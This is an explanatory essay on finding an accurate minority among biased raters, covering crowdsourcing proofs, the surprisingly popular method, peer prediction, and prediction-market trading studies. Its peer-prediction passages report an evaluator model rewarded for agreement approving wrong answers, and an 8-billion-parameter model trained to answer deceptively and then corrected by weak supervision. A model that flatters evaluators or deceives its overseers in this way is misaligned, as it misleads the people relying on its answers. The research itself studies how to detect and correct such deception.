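Many tasks, such as translating a paragraph or drawing an interesting picture, have no single right answer to put in an answer key. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) gives these examples and asks what an organiser can achieve instead by personally evaluating a small number of items after the raters have finished.

In their model, an unknown group of raters is reliable. These raters make independent errors and, on average, judge items as the organiser would. The others can do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. The reliable group may be a minority. Let α be its share of all raters, β the share of items the organiser wants to select, and ε the loss of average quality that the organiser will tolerate, on a scale from 0 to 1. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that it is enough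 for each rater to judge a number of randomly chosen items on the order of

1 / (βα³ε⁴),

and for the organiser to judge a number on the order of

log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²).

The organiser can then, with at least 99% probability, select items whose average quality is at most ε below that of the best possible selection. Neither number grows with the number of raters or items.

Reliable raters must roughly agree with one another, and the proof uses this to show that they form a cluster containing a share α of all raters. There can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size, or five if α is 0.2. The organiser can rate a few items, compare those ratings with each cluster's, and follow the cluster that matches best. Finding the clusters is the hard part, because any two raters will usually have no items in common, so the algorithm has to infer the missing ratings from the pattern in the whole table.

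When the reliable raters are a minority, no method could identify them without some of the organiser's own ratings. Steinhardt and colleagues imagine dishonest raters who copy the reliable group's behaviour exactly but shuffle the items, so that they praise the wrong ones just as consistently. No one could tell from the ratings which group was honest. The Dawid-Skene method has the same problem when it cannot distinguish accuracies of 35% and 90% from accuracies of 65% and 10%.

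Checking a group takes much less work than checking each of its members. On flattering questions, the majority verdict is nearly always right in the group of twenty and nearly always wrong in the group of eighty, so two or three trusted evaluations would be enough to choose between the groups.

The number of evaluations required limits the guarantee's practical use. With α = 0.2, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring unspecified constant factors, the formulas give about 900 evaluations for the organiser and 2.5 million for each rater. Halving α, the reliable share, multiplies each rater's evaluations by eight. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the raters' figure is probably higher than necessary, while the organiser's is close to the minimum. The theorem is best read as a proof that an organiser can in principle recover a reliable minority without having to do more evaluations as the crowd grows.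 It also requires the organiser to know a lower limit for α and to have good judgement on the items being rated.

### Surprisingly popular answers

An organiser with no trusted answers can still ask judges to predict how others will answer, as well as to give their own answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than the judges predicted.

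Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, and they also expect to be outnumbered. Suppose that 65% answer yes and predict, on average, that 80% of people will say yes, while the other 35% answer no and predict 70%. The average prediction is

0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 70% = 76.5%.

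Only 65% actually said yes, so "yes" is less popular than expected and "no" wins, which is correct.

Prelec and colleagues explain the rule by imagining two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would say yes. It isn't, and 60% say yes. A majority says yes in both worlds, so a majority vote cannot distinguish them. People know these two percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions of the yes share fall in between. If they start out thinking the two worlds equally likely and treat their own opinion as evidence, yes-voters predict 78% and no-voters 66%. The average prediction is then about 73% in the world where 60% say yes, and about 77% in the world where 90% do. The actual yes share falls below the average prediction only when "no" is correct.

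Weighting votes by confidence cannot reliably find the correct answer when the majority is wrong, even if the voters are ideal reasoners. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions with the same votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers. In their data, people who wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania were about as confident as people who correctly said it is not.

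The rule was tested on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, including 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. The art results come closest to the problem of an accurate minority. When shown a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising it as expensive, but a majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

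If the eighty raters expect 90% of people to choose the flattering answer and the twenty expect 70%, the average prediction is 86%. The actual share is 80%, lower than predicted, so the correct answer wins. If everyone expects 75%, the flattering answer wins. People who have no idea what others think tend to guess near 50%, and the rule then returns the majority's answer. This may be why the rule helped less with general knowledge, where most of the average predictions were between 40 and 60%. The rule can also overturn a correct majority if people overestimate how obvious the right answer is. If the available evidence misleads everyone, there is no accurate minority to find.

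Later tests on future events gave much weaker results. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three preregistered studies in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Events | Judges | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games | All participants | 53.9% | 51.4% |
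| | Top scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US election races | All participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| | Self-declared experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| | Top scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | All participants, most of them knowledgeable | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The method beat the majority vote in each of the three knowledgeable groups, but the largest gain was three or four election races, which could easily be chance. It did worst among people who merely called themselves experts. A knowledge test is itself a set of check questions, so these results do little to show that predictions about others can replace such questions.

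*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) uses the same information to weight probability forecasts. Each forecaster's weight is proportional to the gap between their own probability and the average they expect from others. Suppose each of the eighty gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 and expects others to average 0.35, while each of the twenty gives it 0.9 and expects 0.4. Each of the twenty then gets ten times the weight of each of the eighty, which raises the combined forecast from 0.42 to 0.73.

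On 500 true-or-false science statements, a version that also pushed the combined forecasts towards 0 or 1 scored about six points better than a simple average on a 100-point accuracy scale. The improvement over the other methods came mainly from the harder questions, where expertise varied more. The weights depend on people knowing when they have unusual information, so someone who is certain of a wrong answer and knows that everyone else disagrees would also get a large weight.

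Language models may need a different rule. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) calculated models' predictions of one another's answers from how often their answers had coincided on other questions, instead of asking the models for predictions. In a simulation with two possible answers and four models with accuracies of 60, 70, 80 and 90%, a majority vote was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular answer was right 79.9% of the time. An inverted version of the surprisingly popular rule was right 90.5% of the time.

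One of their examples shows why. Two models are always right and two guess at random. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. The two good models always agree, so their agreement is expected, but agreement between the guessers is surprising. The original rule therefore picks the guessers' answer, and the inverted rule picks the good models' answer. But Ai and colleagues assume that no model does worse than chance, which excludes a biased majority.

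They also tested real models on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where at least two of four models had chosen the same wrong answer. A majority vote got 17.2% of these right and the inverted rule 18.7%. Estimating each model's accuracy from patterns of agreement and then applying log-odds weights raised the figure to 24.8% without using any known answers. This method still got about three out of four questions wrong in the situation where an accurate minority would matter most.

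### Paying judges without a resolution

Even an organiser who can identify accurate judges needs them to report what they really think. Without a known answer to check against, the organiser can only compare reports with one another. The simplest option is to pay judges for agreeing with each other but, like the bonus for matching the majority, this gives the twenty a reason to vote for the flattering answer.

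AI systems trained to agree have the same incentive. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier scheme in which one model writes answers, another evaluates them, and both are rewarded for agreeing. If the writer is supposed to answer correctly but doesn't, the evaluator can earn more by approving the answer than by marking it wrong.

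Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that reward a report for the information it carries about other people's reports. A well-known example is the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004. It pays people for accurately predicting the distribution of answers, and it scores their own answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. With the figures for Philadelphia, a "no" earns about ln(35/23.5) = 0.40 and a "yes" about ln(65/76.5) = −0.16. Someone who holds an unpopular opinion can therefore gain by reporting it if others underestimate how common it is. Prelec and colleagues suggest adding these payments to the surprisingly popular method, because a judge could otherwise help a favourite answer by predicting that few people will choose it.

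Chen and colleagues use a payment that needs no predictions. Several models judge whether answers are correct. For each pair of judges, the organiser counts the answers both marked correct, those both marked incorrect, and those they split on in each direction. The determinant of this two-by-two table is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts. If two judges approve 8 of 20 answers together, reject 8 together and split on the other 4, two each way, the determinant is 8 × 8 − 2 × 2 = 60. If both approve all 20, it is 20 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0. The second pair always agrees but earns nothing, because its reports don't distinguish one answer from another. To set a judge's payment, the organiser calculates the determinant it shares with each other judge separately for two halves of the tasks, multiplies the two results, and adds up these products over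 all the other judges.

This payment could favour the twenty. If half of the answers are correct and the judges err independently, a judge of accuracy p earns from a colleague of accuracy q an expected amount proportional to (2p − 1)²(2q − 1)². Because the terms are squared, consistent disagreement earns as much as consistent agreement. If the eighty are 35% accurate and the twenty are 90% accurate, each of the twenty would earn about seven times as much as one of the eighty, despite usually voting against the majority. The organiser would learn who has information, but would still need one or two trusted answers to learn which side is right.

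The advantage disappears if the eighty share a bias. Suppose they mark every flattering answer as correct, half of the answers are flattering, and flattery is unrelated to correctness. The eighty then agree perfectly, and each earns about ten times as much as one of the twenty, because the payment rewards any signal that many judges share, whether it is truth or flattery.

Chen and colleagues prove that judges earn the most under their rule by reporting their own opinions, even if those opinions are wrong. A majority vote of these reports then guides the model that writes the answers. In their experiments, the procedure improved factual accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods, which suggests that the judging models' opinions were already mostly sound.

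*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to written answers. A separate model, which may be very small, estimates the probability that another participant would give a particular answer, before and after seeing the answer being scored. The score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first. An answer that raises the estimate from 20% to 50% scores ln(2.5), or about 0.9. Qiu and colleagues argue that this method favours better-informed participants, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often predict others' mistakes, while those others cannot predict the solution.

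In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters had learned to give deceptive answers. Training it to prefer answers that scored well under peer prediction restored most of its lost accuracy, although the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well. In separate tests, direct judging became worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times its size.

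In the experiment that produced the training scores, however, only one of the four participants was told to deceive, so the deceiver was in the minority. The main proof also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. Qiu and colleagues show that this assumption can be relaxed when the group is large and varied, but their theorems cover only participants who deceive independently, not those who collude. A biased majority can cause similar trouble without colluding. If most participants favour flattering answers, each flattering answer helps predict the next, so it scores well.

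## Trading records: who sets the price in prediction markets

Election markets avoid the problem that weakens peer prediction, because officials eventually count the votes and traders who were wrong pay those who were right. Some markets also record who made each offer, so researchers can look for the accurate minority directly and check whether its members set the price.

### The 1988 Iowa market

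Forsythe and colleagues developed their marginal-trader argument from a market they ran from 1 June 1988 until the morning after the US presidential election between George Bush and Michael Dukakis. The University of Iowa's lawyers were worried about gambling and securities law, so only members of the university could take part. The 192 traders invested $4,967 altogether, or about $26 each.

A trader paid $2.50 for one share each in Bush, Dukakis, Jesse Jackson and the rest of the field, and could then trade the four shares separately. After the election, a share paid $2.50 times the candidate's fraction of the popular vote. A price of $1.33 for a Bush share therefore implied that Bush would get 53.2% of the vote.

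On the eve of the election, market prices implied 53.2% of the vote for Bush and 45.2% for Dukakis. The result was 53.2% and 45.4%. As a share of the vote for the two main candidates, Bush's lead was 7.9 points, and the prices had implied 8.1. The final polls of six major organisations showed leads of 4.2 to 11.6 points, and the closest was off by 1.2. Those polls were a day or more older than the market's final prices, but prices from the same days as the polls implied leads of 6.9 to 7.2 points, still closer to the result than any single poll. The average of the six polls was 8.5 points, slightly closer than the market had been on those days, so the market was not clearly more accurate than the polls combined.

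Prices were also much steadier than the polls. In late summer the average poll moved from a 17-point lead for Dukakis to a 5-point lead for Bush within a few weeks, while the market hardly changed. This steadiness is less impressive because most traders had left campus and only 15 shares changed hands in the first three weeks of August. From September, when trading was busy, new polls had no detectable effect on prices, so the traders do not seem to have been copying the polls.

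The traders were partisan. After the third debate, 80% of Dukakis supporters thought Dukakis had done better than Bush, but only 22% of Bush supporters agreed. Traders also bet on these opinions. After the first debate, those who thought Bush had won raised the Bush portion of their holdings in the two main candidates by about 5 percentage points, while those who thought Dukakis had won cut it by 4. The bias was widespread, not limited to a few rich partisans. On an average day, 62% of active Bush supporters bought more Bush shares than they sold, and 68% of active Dukakis supporters did the same with Dukakis shares.

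### The 22 marginal traders

Traders in such a market can place two kinds of order. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, and it waits in a queue until someone accepts it. A market order accepts the best offer already waiting. If the cheapest Bush share on offer costs $1.34, a trader who places a market order to buy pays $1.34, and the person who posted the limit order has set the price.

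Forsythe and colleagues used this distinction to define a marginal trader as someone who, on at least three days between 18 October and 7 November, either ended the day with a standing offer within two cents of the last price or had a standing offer that another trader accepted. Twenty-two people qualified. Somewhat stricter or looser definitions gave much the same results.

| | 22 marginal traders | 170 other traders |
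|---|---|---|
| Average investment | $56 | $21 |
| Median return, whole market | 9.6% | 0% |
| Median return, after 17 October | 11.6% | 0% |
| Share who were men | 100% | 68% |
| Partisan gap in Bush shares | 0.6 a day | 2.7 a day |
| Partisan gap in Dukakis shares | 2.5 a day | 3.0 a day |

The partisan gap is the difference between the two camps' average daily net purchases (purchases minus sales). If Bush supporters buy one more Bush share than they sell and Dukakis supporters sell one more than they buy, the gap is 2.

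The 22 traders were no more Republican than the rest and, apart from sex, were demographically similar to them. Together they had invested about a quarter of the total, so the others would have outweighed them three to one if the price had been an average weighted by wealth.

Forsythe and colleagues concluded that the marginal traders showed no sign of partisan bias. Their figures for Bush shares support this, but those for Dukakis shares hardly do. The gap among the 22 was nearly as large as among the 170, but it was not statistically significant because such a small group's trading varied greatly from day to day. The figures are also group totals, and the 22 included only a dozen or so Bush supporters. Over the whole market, those few sold about 140 more Dukakis shares than they bought, twice the figure for the far more numerous Bush supporters among the 170. They may have had good reasons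 to sell, but the data cannot show that they were unbiased.

Marginal traders' higher returns also do not prove that they judged the election better. A trader who keeps an offer to buy just below the price and an offer to sell just above it earns the difference whenever impatient traders accept both. This takes patience and attention, but no special insight into the election. By definition, marginal traders are the people who trade this way, so their profits may come partly from waiting for others to accept their offers.

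Forsythe and colleagues also thought that the marginal traders were good at telling real news from noise. On 52 of 64 days without a large price movement, these traders did not buy Bush shares as the price rose or sell them as it fell. On three of the four days with a large movement, they traded in the same direction as the price. But sellers tend to accept standing offers to buy when the price is falling, so limit orders alone would produce much of the pattern on quiet days, and four days with large movements are too few to show much.

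The larger stakes could cause better judgement as well as indicate it. Siemroth proposes that people with more money in a market have more reason to study the question, and that their larger trades move the price towards what they have learned. If this is right, an organiser could make some judges more accurate by raising their stakes, as well as identify those who are already accurate.

No one ran the same market without the 22 traders, so we cannot know what the price would have been without them.

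### Two opposing camps

Forsythe and colleagues considered two other explanations for the accurate forecast. One was luck, which they thought unlikely because they had since run seven more election markets and only one, on an Illinois Senate race, had produced a poor forecast. The other was that the traders' biases had offset each other.

They rejected offsetting biases as the explanation because the traders' preferences did not match the result. Bush supporters made up 48.1% of traders at enrolment and 46.7% by election day. These supporters held 55.2% of the market's value at enrolment and 49.7% at the end. Bush won about 54% of the vote for the two main candidates, so a market that only reflected its traders' preferences on election day would have underestimated his share.

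But the Iowa market could have been accurate even if every trader was biased, because biases can cancel without the traders resembling the voters. Suppose every trader starts from a sound estimate and then adds five points to their own candidate's share. If each camp has half of the money, the errors cancel exactly. If Bush supporters held 49.7% of the money and Dukakis supporters the rest, a wealth-weighted average would miss Bush's share by only 0.03 points. If Bush supporters held 55.2%, the figure at enrolment, it would miss by about half a point.

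Having two camps also made the marginal traders' work easier. Forsythe and colleagues describe them as buying Dukakis shares from Bush supporters, who undervalued them, and selling them to Dukakis supporters, who overvalued them. Each sale returned cash for the next purchase, so they could make many trades with a modest sum. If nearly everyone had overrated Dukakis, the 22 would have had few people to buy from. They would have had to bet against the crowd with a quarter of the money and hold that position until the election.

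The eighty raters who prefer the flattering answer are like this one-sided crowd. The most famous case of a few accurate traders correcting a biased market is therefore weaker evidence about a biased majority than it first appears.

### Price setters and price takers

Oliven and Rietz (1995), in *Suckers are Born but Markets are Made*, looked for trades that were mistakes whatever the trader thought about the election. They studied Iowa's 1992 vote-share market, where one Bush share and one Clinton share together always paid $1. Traders could always buy a pair from the exchange, or sell one back, for $1.

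Traders had two ways to get a Bush share. Suppose the cheapest one on offer costs 48 cents and the highest bid for a Clinton share is 54 cents. A trader can pay 48 cents, or buy a pair of Bush and Clinton shares for $1 and sell the Clinton share for 54 cents, so the Bush share costs 46 cents. Paying 48 cents is therefore a mistake, whatever the trader thinks of Bush's chances.

Among 5,858 orders in the presidential market, price takers, who accepted a standing offer, made such mistakes 37.7% of the time. Price setters, who posted a new best offer, made them 5.39% of the time. Traders with more education, market experience and financial knowledge made fewer mistakes. Despite these mistakes, election-eve prices missed the candidates' vote shares by an average of 0.2 points, while the major polls' average errors ranged from 1.2 to 3.8 points.

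Price takers face a harder test than price setters, which probably explains some of the sevenfold difference in their error rates. A price taker fails whenever the other route would have been cheaper, which will often happen to someone who never checks. A price setter fails only by posting an offer so generous that others can make a riskless profit from it. The mistakes also measure carelessness rather than political bias, and a careful trader can still be wrong about an election.

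The published version of *Suckers Are Born but Markets Are Made* describes price setters and price takers as self-selected types. As with stakes, the more careful people take on the influential role.

Gruca and Rietz (2023), in *Peering into the Black Box*, found that the types are less distinct than this suggests. They examined Iowa's 2020 market on whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win more votes, in which 355 active traders exchanged contracts worth about $71,500. Orders that set prices were again more rational and more profitable on average than other completed orders. But the same person often traded sensibly at some times and carelessly at others, which they attribute to limited attention. Accuracy seems to depend partly on the occasion, not only on the person, which would make it harder to identify good judges once and then rely on them.

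One participant in the 2020 market single-handedly arbitraged the Biden and Trump contracts. One of each was together worth $1, and whenever traders' offers priced the pair above or below that, this person traded until the difference was gone. The trader made $186.52 on 19,889 pairs in 4,544 transactions, or just under one cent a pair. This generally kept the sum of the two prices within a tenth of a cent of $1.

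The arbitrageur had a striking influence for one person, but used it to keep the prices consistent with each other. Consistent prices can still be wrong, since 30 cents for Biden and 70 cents for Trump add up to $1, and so does the reverse. This trader took almost no risk, whereas correcting a mistaken forecast involves a real risk of loss.

Another episode shows traders correcting an actual error in the forecast. On 15 October 2020, someone placed orders over 20 minutes for 16.7 million Biden contracts, far more than existed. Only 637 contracts were traded, but those trades pushed the price from 78.2 to 85.0 cents. Within two hours, someone was offering Biden contracts at 77.7 cents again. However, the error was one person's, and most of the market had no reason to share it.

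### Skilled accounts on Polymarket

Much larger records are now available. Polymarket is an exchange whose trades anyone can see on a public blockchain, a shared ledger of transactions. In *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (2026), the finance researchers Gomez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung studied its complete history from 2023 to 2025, with 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion in trades. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, explains how they separated skill from luck:

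1. Take an account that has traded on at least ten events, and keep its choice of events and the size, price and time of every trade.
2. For each event, decide at random whether the account bet for or against, and work out what it would have earned.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times to get a range of results that luck alone could produce.
4. Call the account skilled if its real profit falls in the top 5% of that range.

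By this test, 54,477 accounts were skilled winners, or 3.14% of the total. When they bought, the price tended to rise afterward, and the event was more likely to happen. The Jerusalem Post reports that they also tended to react first to new information. About 29% of accounts made money without passing the test, and about 68% lost money.

The skilled winners and the market makers (a tiny group of traders who constantly offer both to buy and to sell) together made just over 30% of the gains. Nearly all of the rest went to people whom the test classed as lucky. Profit is therefore a poor guide to a person's skill, and an organiser who gave influence to the biggest winners would choose many people who were only lucky.

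Some of the 54,477 must have been lucky too, since about one in twenty accounts that bet at random would pass. To account for this, Gomez-Cram and colleagues classified accounts on one set of events and checked them on another. Of the accounts that looked skilled on the first set, 44% also did on the second, compared with about 10% in studies of mutual-fund managers. This is well above chance, but more than half still failed the second time.

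They divided the events at random rather than by date, which may have made skill look more persistent than it was. Someone who backed Republicans in many separate races in 2024 would probably have done well in both halves, even if the bets came from loyalty rather than insight. Because the test treats each event as an independent decision, a shared bias that happened to pay off could look like skill.

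Two other studies support a more cautious view. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analysed 588 million Polymarket trades and found that monthly performance persisted only modestly, perhaps because of which accounts stay in the sample. They also found the Iowa pattern, in which successful traders mostly posted limit orders and unsuccessful ones mostly placed market orders. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) examined skill at betting on when something would happen, splitting events by date into an earlier and a later half. Of the accounts that looked skilled in the earlier half, 22.5% also looked skilled in the later half, compared with 9.0% of other accounts.

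*Whether Is Not When* also shows that skilled traders can make money without improving the forecast. Profits and losses from timing came to $836 million, more than the $662 million from betting on whether events would happen at all. Yet prices contained little information about dates, even if the skilled accounts had some. Knowing what those accounts had bought in the past 24 hours hardly improved predictions of whether an event would occur in the next three days.

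#### Insiders

A market can also be accurate because some traders have secret information. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an army sergeant, Gannon Van Dyke, with using classified information about an American operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. The skill test would usually miss such a trader because it excludes anyone who has traded on fewer than ten events.

Gomez-Cram and colleagues searched separately for insiders by looking for new accounts that bet heavily on a single event and then became inactive. They found 1,950. Three matched the Van Dyke case, but Nechepurenko points out that nobody knows how many of the others were insiders. Stephanie reports in *Polymarket's "smart money" is just 3% of users, study finds* that the suspected insiders moved prices faster than skilled traders did, but only in isolated events. Akey and colleagues think inside information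 is unlikely to explain the largest winners' gains.

Whether accurate traders rely on good judgement or private information matters for judging AI because raters usually have no private information. The twenty accurate raters see the same two answers as the other eighty and do better by noticing the error. If prediction markets were accurate mainly because of leaks, they would be a poor model for these raters. The evidence so far suggests that they are not, although a test based on profits cannot distinguish good judgement from private information in any individual case.

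#### What the crowd contributes

The other 97% of accounts are still useful, because skilled traders need people to trade with and profit from the losses of the unskilled. Brown and Yang's *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* uses a natural experiment to test what happens when the crowd shrinks. Every other year, the annual Queen's Club tennis tournament clashes with a major football tournament that draws bettors away. In those years, betting prices on the tennis were significantly less informative.

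The result does not show whether the missing bettors were well informed or only made it worthwhile for others to be well informed. Either way, an organiser who kept only the most accurate traders might make the market less accurate.

### Partisanship on Kalshi

The best evidence on a one-sided crowd in an election market comes from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange that began offering election contracts a month before the 2024 vote. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) examined $338 million of purchases there. The traders were 86% male and half were under 30. Most of the money came from Democratic areas, although critics had suggested that such a crowd would favour Trump. Weighted by volume, the traders' home areas had voted 28% Republican.

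People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the lowest returns. Those who made more than 5,000 trades put 64% of theirs on Trump in the main contract and had the highest returns. Crane and Strumpf also measured how closely traders' bets followed the politics of their home areas. The partisan gap was about 7 percentage points among casual traders and zero among those with more than 100 trades.

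The marginal-trader argument seems to hold here against a majority that leaned one way, which the Iowa data could not show. But the frequent traders were a minority only by headcount. They accounted for 93% of the volume, so an average weighted by money traded would also have mostly reflected their views. The result supports giving people influence according to their stakes, as long as the accurate people hold most of the stakes.

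Crane and Strumpf did not know how traders voted, so they inferred politics from zip codes. A Trump supporter in a Democratic city would count mostly as a Democrat, which blurs any real link between politics and betting. The steady decline in the gap from casual to frequent traders is still informative, unless zip codes are a worse guide to the politics of frequent traders than of casual ones. A gap of zero shows that frequent traders' bets did not follow local politics, but those bets could still have been wrong.

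The comparison measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better. In the last month of the national race, Kalshi's average score was 0.185, while three forecasting models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. That difference depends on a single result. Kalshi's prices gave Trump about a 57% chance on average, and the models gave him 50 or 51%. If Harris had won, Kalshi would have scored about 0.33 and the models about 0.25. Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so the states are far from seven independent tests.

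Prices did worse where little money was at stake. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 races for the House of Representatives six days before the election, and they attracted only $236,000. Kalshi scored 0.241 on these races, worse than the polling site FiveThirtyEight's 0.192. The sample is small and the period short, but the marginal-trader argument would predict this result, since traders could make little profit by correcting a mistake.

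A limit on stakes may have a similar effect. PredictIt, another US exchange, capped each trader's investment in a contract at $850. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans put 58%, a gap of 22 points. Crane and Strumpf argue that the cap prevented traders who cared only about profit from investing enough to set the price. PredictIt's 2024 forecast was also worse than those of the exchanges without such a cap. However, the 22-point gap is not directly comparable with the 7 points on Kalshi, because it comes from actual party registration and a different election.

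### Where errors persist

Prices on the main platforms are accurate overall. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, highlights an analysis of about a million resolved contracts and questions, in which events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. But the analysis also found systematic errors in some important areas.

In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) examined 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that political prices were persistently too close to 50%. Favourites won more often than their prices implied, and longshots won less often.

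Le measured this with a calibration slope. Setting aside any general lean towards yes or no, the slope b relates the price to how often the event really happens:

log-odds of the event = b × log-odds of the price.

A slope of 1 means prices match how often events happen, and a slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%. For political trades on Kalshi, the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts. A price of 70 cents therefore corresponded to a real probability of about 73% in the smallest trades and about 81% in the largest.

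In Kalshi's political markets, prices were less accurate when trades were larger. This is a reason not to assume that larger stakes always bring better judgement, but the evidence is limited. Le found no robust difference on Polymarket and almost none in other subjects on Kalshi. A "large" trade could cost as little as $70, and one large trader may split an order into many small ones. Large trades may also be more common in markets that were hard to price for other reasons, so the figures do not show that big bettors caused the error.

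#### Optimism about people's own goals

Prices on Manifold, a play-money site where anyone can open a market, show a clearer error in one direction. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 6,150 markets in which users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. Events happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points in markets about outside events. Comparing markets at the same price level reduced the extra optimism in the personal markets to 2.2 points, and comparing markets opened by the same people reduced it to 1.9.

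The crowd introduced the error. Nearly all of these markets opened at the default price of 50%, and prices were not too optimistic at that stage. They became too optimistic within a day of trading, even in markets where the person concerned never traded. Traders quickly lowered prices in markets about outside events towards the lower rate at which such things usually happen, but they mostly failed to do this when the question was about someone's goal. Prices were not too high when the question was about something the person would not want, such as falling ill.

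Traders could have profited, though only in play money, by betting against these hopes. One possible reason an accurate minority didn't correct the error is that the markets were small, with a median of nine traders other than the person concerned. Traders also knew little about the person's habits or progress. Even those who had dealt with the person before chose the winning side no more often than strangers did.

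Much of the correction came late and from the person whose goal the market was about. That person's orders accounted for 38% of the eventual movement towards the truth, compared with 9% for the creators of markets about outside events. In markets about personal goals, the best-informed minority was often a single person, and 40% of the time that person had not traded before the final price.

An organiser who knew about the optimism could try lowering all the prices. *Crowds Believe in You* tested a correction of this kind learned from earlier markets, and it improved later forecasts by only 1.5%. Lowering every price by a few points removes the average error, but it does not show which people will finish their thesis.

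## Controlled experiments with markets and forecasters

Researchers cannot tell from trading records what the price would have been without the most accurate traders. Experiments can get closer to an answer, because researchers can remove the market and keep the forecasters, or put different people into the same market. This helps show whether accurate prices come from how a market distributes influence or simply from having good forecasters.

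### Accuracy without a market

Blackwell and Pickford (2011), in *The wisdom of the few or the wisdom of the many?*, asked students to predict the class average on an exam. The task had no role for marginal traders, yet the predictions were about as accurate as those of the Iowa election markets. Students with better grades did not predict more accurately, and those who did well on one prediction task did not tend to do well on another.

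This shows that such accuracy is possible without marginal traders. It doesn't show that Iowa's marginal traders were unnecessary, because the students probably had no strong shared bias to correct, so their errors could largely cancel, as in the ox-weighing contest.

Blackwell and Pickford also question whether accurate people know they are accurate, which they must know to stake more than others. In an earlier laboratory market, the less biased traders traded more often and more aggressively, and correctly judged that they were outperforming the rest. But the experimenters asked for this judgment only after trading ended, when the traders could remember which trades had made money.

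### Elite forecasters in markets and polls

Some people forecast better than others year after year. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Its volunteers estimated the chances of events in geopolitics, economics and public health. After each season of about nine months, the project invited the top 2% of forecasters in each group to become "superforecasters".

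Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared these elite forecasters with ordinary ones in the fourth season, when both answered the same 136 questions. Some people from each group traded play-money contracts in a market. Others worked in teams in a prediction poll, where they stated their probabilities directly and a formula combined them. The table gives the average Brier scores.

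| | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

The error scale runs from 0 to 2, twice the range of the Kalshi scores, so a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Replacing ordinary forecasters with elite ones cut the error by about a fifth in both polls and markets, although the ordinary crowds were more than three times as large. Polls did slightly better than markets, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

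Most of the gap between the two elite groups came from market prices that were too close to 50%. The poll formula pushed its combined forecasts away from 50%, for example from 70% to about 75%. When Atanasov and colleagues applied the same adjustment to the elite market's prices, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161.

The choice of people also mattered more than the choice of weights. The poll formula favoured recent forecasts and people with good records. In the ordinary teams, the most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one. A simple average of the ordinary crowd's forecasts would have scored 0.228, and the full formula improved this to 0.203. A simple average of the elite forecasters' predictions scored 0.166.

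Atanasov and colleagues drew ten pairs of teams from the ten elite teams, with 24 to 28 people in each pair, and took the simple average of each pair's forecasts. The pairs' mean score was 0.176, and every pair beat the whole ordinary crowd, even when the full formula was applied to the crowd's forecasts. But the elite forecasters were very committed. On average, they answered more than 70% of the questions and made over five forecasts on each.

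The ordinary forecasters' combined probabilities matched how often events happened about as closely as the elite's did, so they were not a biased majority like the eighty raters. The elite did better entirely because they were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. The experiment shows that a small group of better forecasters can beat a large group of decent ones, but it is weaker evidence that such a group can correct an error most people share.

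The groups also differed in ways other than selection. Every elite forecaster had completed at least one season, while 62% of the ordinary ones were new. The project paid for elite forecasters to attend workshops, and in the polls it gave them elite teammates. Traders in the market worked alone, so good teammates cannot explain the elite's advantage there, but experience, training and extra motivation might explain some of it.

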